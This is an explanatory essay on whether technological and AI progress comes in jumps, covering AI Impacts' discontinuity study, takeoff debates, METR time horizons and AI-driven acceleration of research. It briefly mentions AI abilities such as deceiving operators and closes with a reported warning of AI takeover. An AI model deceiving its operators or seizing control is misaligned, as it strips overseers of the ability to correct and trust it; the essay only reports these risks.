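The hyperbola fit past ship sizes well but was a very poor forecast. It implied that ships would become infinitely large, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a bigger one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict AI progress by extending an accelerating curve, since the same advance may be a discontinuity relative to one curve and routine relative to another.

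### Where jumps are common

The researchers classed 16 of their measures as product features, which are qualities that are good for a product to have but are not its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. These had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for the other 22 measures. Lack of attention to these features may explain part of the difference. When people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones. Shipping lines competed for decades for the Blue Riband, the title for the fastest Atlantic liner, and speeds rose gradually. AI Impacts notes that once planes took over, the record seems to have become less of a goal, and progress became less even.

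The choice of measure can also create a jump. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable counts as a jump of two millennia of progress because AI Impacts timed a 140-character message.

If the pattern holds for AI, its overall usefulness should rise more smoothly than abilities that developers are not trying to improve. This would support Christiano's forecast about the economy, but it is less reassuring about abilities such as deceiving operators. The pattern may be partly an illusion, because product features are easier to measure than most things and the investigation includes only three measures of overall value. Those three showed no discontinuities, but their data were especially poor.

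Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If this is typical, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress. But Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking, and the pyramids show that fast progress may not last. Egyptian builders broke the height record five times in about a century, and then nobody beat the last of those pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

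### What remains of the 2018 premise

Grace concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had earlier thought there were few because good examples were hard to find. Then the project found many in places where it wasn't particularly looking, and she decided that its deliberate searches had not been very effective. But part of the increase comes from doubtful cases that only the newer, more systematic method picks up.

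The change matters because an argument for a jump in AI in particular no longer needs to be as strong. Suppose someone offers evidence that is three times as likely if AI will jump as if it won't. A person who gave a jump a 1 percent chance should move to 3 percent, but a person who started at 14 percent should move to 33 percent. Grace can still ask for a special reason to expect a jump in AI, but a fairly weak reason would now be enough to make one a serious possibility.

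But 14 percent is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. The ten events are also not very independent, since four of them involve getting something across the Atlantic faster.

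Poor data can make jumps seem more or less common than they were. Missing records make steady progress look sudden, which may be why two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be leaps of more than a thousand years each. But the method can't detect a jump without at least two earlier data points, and the researchers followed some trends for only a short period. Grace expected many small errors, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large robust events.

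### Sempere's count

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to provide a less biased sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had big discontinuities, including aviation, radar, printing and transistors.

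These big jumps don't have to meet AI Impacts' standard. Sempere guessed that closer study would show a third of them to be large and robust, leaving about 4 in 50 technologies, or roughly 10 percent after generous rounding. Technologies that did jump took 88 years on average to do so, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that came later. This suggests a yearly chance of about 1 percent for a technology that jumps at some point. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30 percent chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if so, a 2 percent chance each year, but admitted that the adjustment was not principled. Together these figures imply about a 5 percent chance of such a jump over a decade.

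Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but the measurements are much worse. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia entries and personal judgment, and suspected that an interest in discontinuities had led to some false positives. A member of the AI Impacts team objected in the comments that the categories vary too much in breadth. Robotics includes so many technologies that one of them has probably jumped, whereas condoms are a much narrower category. Sempere divided the list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24 percent of each, so breadth doesn't seem to explain the result, though 50 cases are too few to be sure.

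Another comment raises a problem with applying either count to AI. If a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, its spending would have been ten thousand times theirs. But the largest AI training runs had been growing so fast that this increase would amount to slightly less than four years of progress, and AI Impacts would not record a discontinuity. The rarity of century-sized jumps is therefore only modest reassurance about AI, because in a field that moves this fast, an advance could transform the world without amounting to anywhere near a century of past progress.

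One commenter made a more sweeping objection, that with enough hindsight almost anything looks continuous on some graph, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. Sempere answered that this kind of hindsight would only hide jumps, so 24 percent would then be a lower bound. That is a fair defence of the count, but it doesn't address the point about surprise, because a trend that specialists can follow from year to year gives little warning to people who have never heard of it.

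### World output and the choice of comparison

AI Impacts also checked Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff against the history of the world economy. The definition, generalized to any number of years $n$, requires output to double over some period of $4n$ years before it first doubles in $n$ years. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which include the beginning of agriculture, although it had never before doubled within 24,000 years.

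The older case is less certain because the records are sparse. Just before it, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. All growth since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, meets the criterion. Five thousand years without an exception is good support for Christiano, but farming, one of the few changes that people regard as comparable to AGI, may not have met his criterion.

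A base rate depends on the choice of reference class, and AI belongs to many. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the old phrase "reference class tennis" for debates in which people hit analogies back and forth. One person argues that AI progress will be slow because AI is an invention like the computer, and another that it will be fast because AI is an invention like the nuclear bomb. Alexander parodies this with the argument that it will be slow because AI's metal case makes it like a turtle. Christiano prefers to compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, computers, ships, chess programs and world output. Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, the evolution of humans from apes and some recent AI systems.

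The case studies make it harder to win the argument with historical examples, because several of the examples don't clearly support the person who chose them. Christiano's examples include ships, one of which was the *Great Eastern*, and the agricultural revolution, which may be an exception to his own criterion. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers, who made the first plane that could fly properly, and Sempere counts aviation as a big jump. But in AI Impacts' record of airspeeds from 1903 to 1976, the only substantial discontinuity is one of 19 years, when a British jet broke the record in 1956. By 2013 Yudkowsky had listed most of the competing analogies and concluded that they contradicted one another too much to settle the question, so people had to reason about how AI itself would work. Alexander observed that Yudkowsky still found it hard to stop using them.

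## AI progress since 2018 as a test of the two views

One of the eleven arguments on Grace's list was based on past progress in AI. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AI Impacts had heard people describe it as a discontinuity, at least in one system's ability to play several games. Grace had not investigated the claim, but she questioned whether anyone had put much effort into that ability, and said that one jump among so many lines of AI research would not help her predict where another would occur.

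Grace's test for recent AI was whether it had produced a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Finding one might raise her expectation of a jump by more than one extra case would on its own, because it would suggest that the many people who expect a jump are right, even if nobody has found a good explicit argument for it.

Grace's team checked two AI trends, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. ImageNet is a poor test because there were only two earlier years of competition data.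 Still, AlexNet led most of the field to take up deep learning, even though its improvement was far too small to count as a substantial discontinuity.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

The argument moved to language models after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, showed that GPT-3 continued an existing trend in text prediction. The usual measure is perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

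The writer Gwern Branwen and Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was important because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, not because of its perplexity, and that nobody had predicted where on the smooth curve such useful abilities would appear. Their reply is compatible with Barnett's trend. Developers train language models to predict text, so Grace would expect steady progress there, while the useful abilities were largely by-products. The trend is therefore good evidence about what developers were optimising, but much weaker evidence about everything else.

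In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict scoring produced much of the suddenness. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the score goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. With partial credit for each correct digit, the score would rise in step with $p$, without the sudden jump.

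Later work restored part of the original claim. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models perform at chance until their prediction error falls below a certain level, even on a continuous scoring scale. And a partly correct answer is of little use to someone who needs all ten digits, so a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still be a jump in usefulness.

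### How long a task AI can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed a measure closer to useful work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it then fits a curve that amounts to

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

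where $t$ is the time a person needs, $P$ is the model's chance of success and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls. The time horizon $h$ is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

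METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot METR updated in November 2026, and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

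Grace's unit of years works badly on a trend this fast. If a measure doubles every $d$ months, an advance that comes $y$ years early multiplies it by $2^{12y/d}$:

| Doubling time | One year early | Ten years early |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 145,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | about 1 billion-fold |

Even at the slower rate, a ten-year jump from a horizon of one hour would need a model that could do 145,000 hours of work, or about 70 working years. Such a jump would be obvious without any measurement, so the lack of a ten-year discontinuity in these data is very weak evidence for gradual progress. A more useful test is whether any model has come even one year ahead of the trend.

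### Did the trend break?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the record scores. The best ordinary language models gained 6 points a year from March 2023. The best reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

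The second line starts 4.7 points above the first, which is about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. A jump equal to ten years of progress at that rate would have been 60 points, more than the entire 36-point gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The larger change was in the slope, which resembles the pattern in Grace's case studies, where jumps tended to coincide with changes in the speed of progress.

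Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the 2024 break by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later data. A jump followed by a steeper line did best on the index, on METR's horizons and on a set of mathematics tests. A single straight line did best on a fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and on those curves there was no jump in 2024, just as the *Great Eastern* was barely ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

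GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it led the index for almost a year, a record. It scored 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the rate that followed. But Grace's method compares an advance with the rate of progress before it, and Epoch's trend for ordinary models starts with GPT-4.

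Another problem with time horizons is that equal multiples may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady rise in ability would look like a burst of progress as models passed through the easier range. The estimate of the overall pace is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

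By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend. But it said the tests could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. They could have detected a model far below the trend but not one far above it, so the finding relies partly on the small amount of extra information Anthropic supplied.

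METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Progress on work that needs judgment may be slower, or it may have started later. There is no long record of it to extrapolate from.

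Figures from real work are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These gaps equal a little over five doublings, or less than two years of progress at the recent pace. Naam adds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer than this estimate.

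### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on, because their views differ most about the period just before the world changes beyond recognition. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the terms. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

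In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky had based their bet on a public challenge that required a system released before the contest and proofs that a computer could check. These models were unreleased and wrote in ordinary prose. But Yudkowsky had objected to the release condition from the start, and his figure was for the ability existing by the end of 2025. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved the hardest problem, which is consistent with the 4 percent forecast.

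Yudkowsky's win provides $\log_2(0.16/0.08)=1$ bit of evidence in his favor. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained only $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that outcome. Christiano added that neither of them had studied the question carefully, so a smaller update would be reasonable.

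The bet was also a poor test of whether progress jumps. Christiano said beforehand that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so his view didn't imply a strong prediction about it. Yet he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. It's hard to see why the result should change his estimate that much if it is such weak evidence about continuity.

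Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the problems for difficulty, and he rated the five that the models solved between 5 and 25. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, where it solved four of the six problems. The unsolved problem of 2025 was rated 50. Epoch concluded that the models had mainly become more reliable, since they had one submission each and made no logical errors in five proofs. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck in 2022, pointing out that an AI with four attempts might well get one easy year.

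### Research mathematics in 2026

Within about a year of the Olympiad result, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore made progress on roughly 9 percent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

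Whether this was a jump depends heavily on the measure. The number of famous problems solved by AI had been close to zero, so any rise looks enormous, as with the first Xootr scooter. 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero, is a stranger case. For decades the best methods took time that grew roughly as $n^2$. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) cut the exponent to 1.9992, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model had found. The gain is tiny, but the exponent had not improved on 2 before, so by Grace's arithmetic it equals infinitely many years of progress. The result also refuted an assumption on which researchers had built many other results.

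Grace suggests replacing a measure that starts at zero with an older and broader one. A natural choice is the number of long-standing problems that mathematicians settle each year by any means. This number must have risen steeply in 2026, although how many years of progress at the earlier rate the rise represents depends on which problems one counts. People had been working on these problems for decades or longer, so this is probably the closest that AI has come to meeting the test Grace set in 2018.

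The ability behind the results seems to have grown step by step, from four Olympiad problems in 2024 to five in 2025 and then to research. The best human experts have failed to solve open problems, so an AI slightly weaker than they are may solve none, while a slightly stronger one may solve hundreds. This is the human-competition threshold from Grace's list. She expected the variation in people's skills to make this threshold less sharp. That may be true in most jobs, but in mathematics only the first proof of a theorem counts.

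The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how fast it has progressed in mathematics. The analogy between mathematics and AI research is reasonable for research that a computer can score, but weaker for choosing what to study, where AI still falls short in METR's tests.

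### When AI speeds up AI research

AI progress up to 2025 fits the gradualist view better than the opposing one. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that developers had greatly expanded both training by trial and error and the overall size of training runs, yet progress "didn't involve any very large jumps". People who expect a jump can answer that they always tied it to AI automating AI research, which had barely begun. Smooth progress before that point can't refute their view, but it does count against the idea that new designs regularly produce huge leaps without such automation.

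In November 2026, METR published evidence about the feedback itself from an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The growth estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

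The same data revived the question of whether progress had jumped once or become faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) granted that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in speed afterwards, but argued that Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast fitted quite well. In either case, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, which puts it one year ahead of its old trend.

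This looks much more like Christiano's account of self-improvement than a nuclear pile going critical within an hour. AI that is moderately useful for AI research has come first, and outsiders have had time to measure it. But the warning time may be short. Even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They estimate that METR's findings imply a speedup that large, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which explains this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast that month, disagreed, giving about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than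 any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. That warning is consistent with expecting continuous progress, since a smooth trend can be very fast. It fits less well with his 2018 forecast that a four-year doubling of world output would come first, as a warning. If output grew by about 3 percent in the year before he spoke, it would have to grow by about 25 percent a year, starting at once, to complete such a doubling by late 2029. A takeover on his timetable would therefore probably come before the doubling, as Yudkowsky had argued it would.
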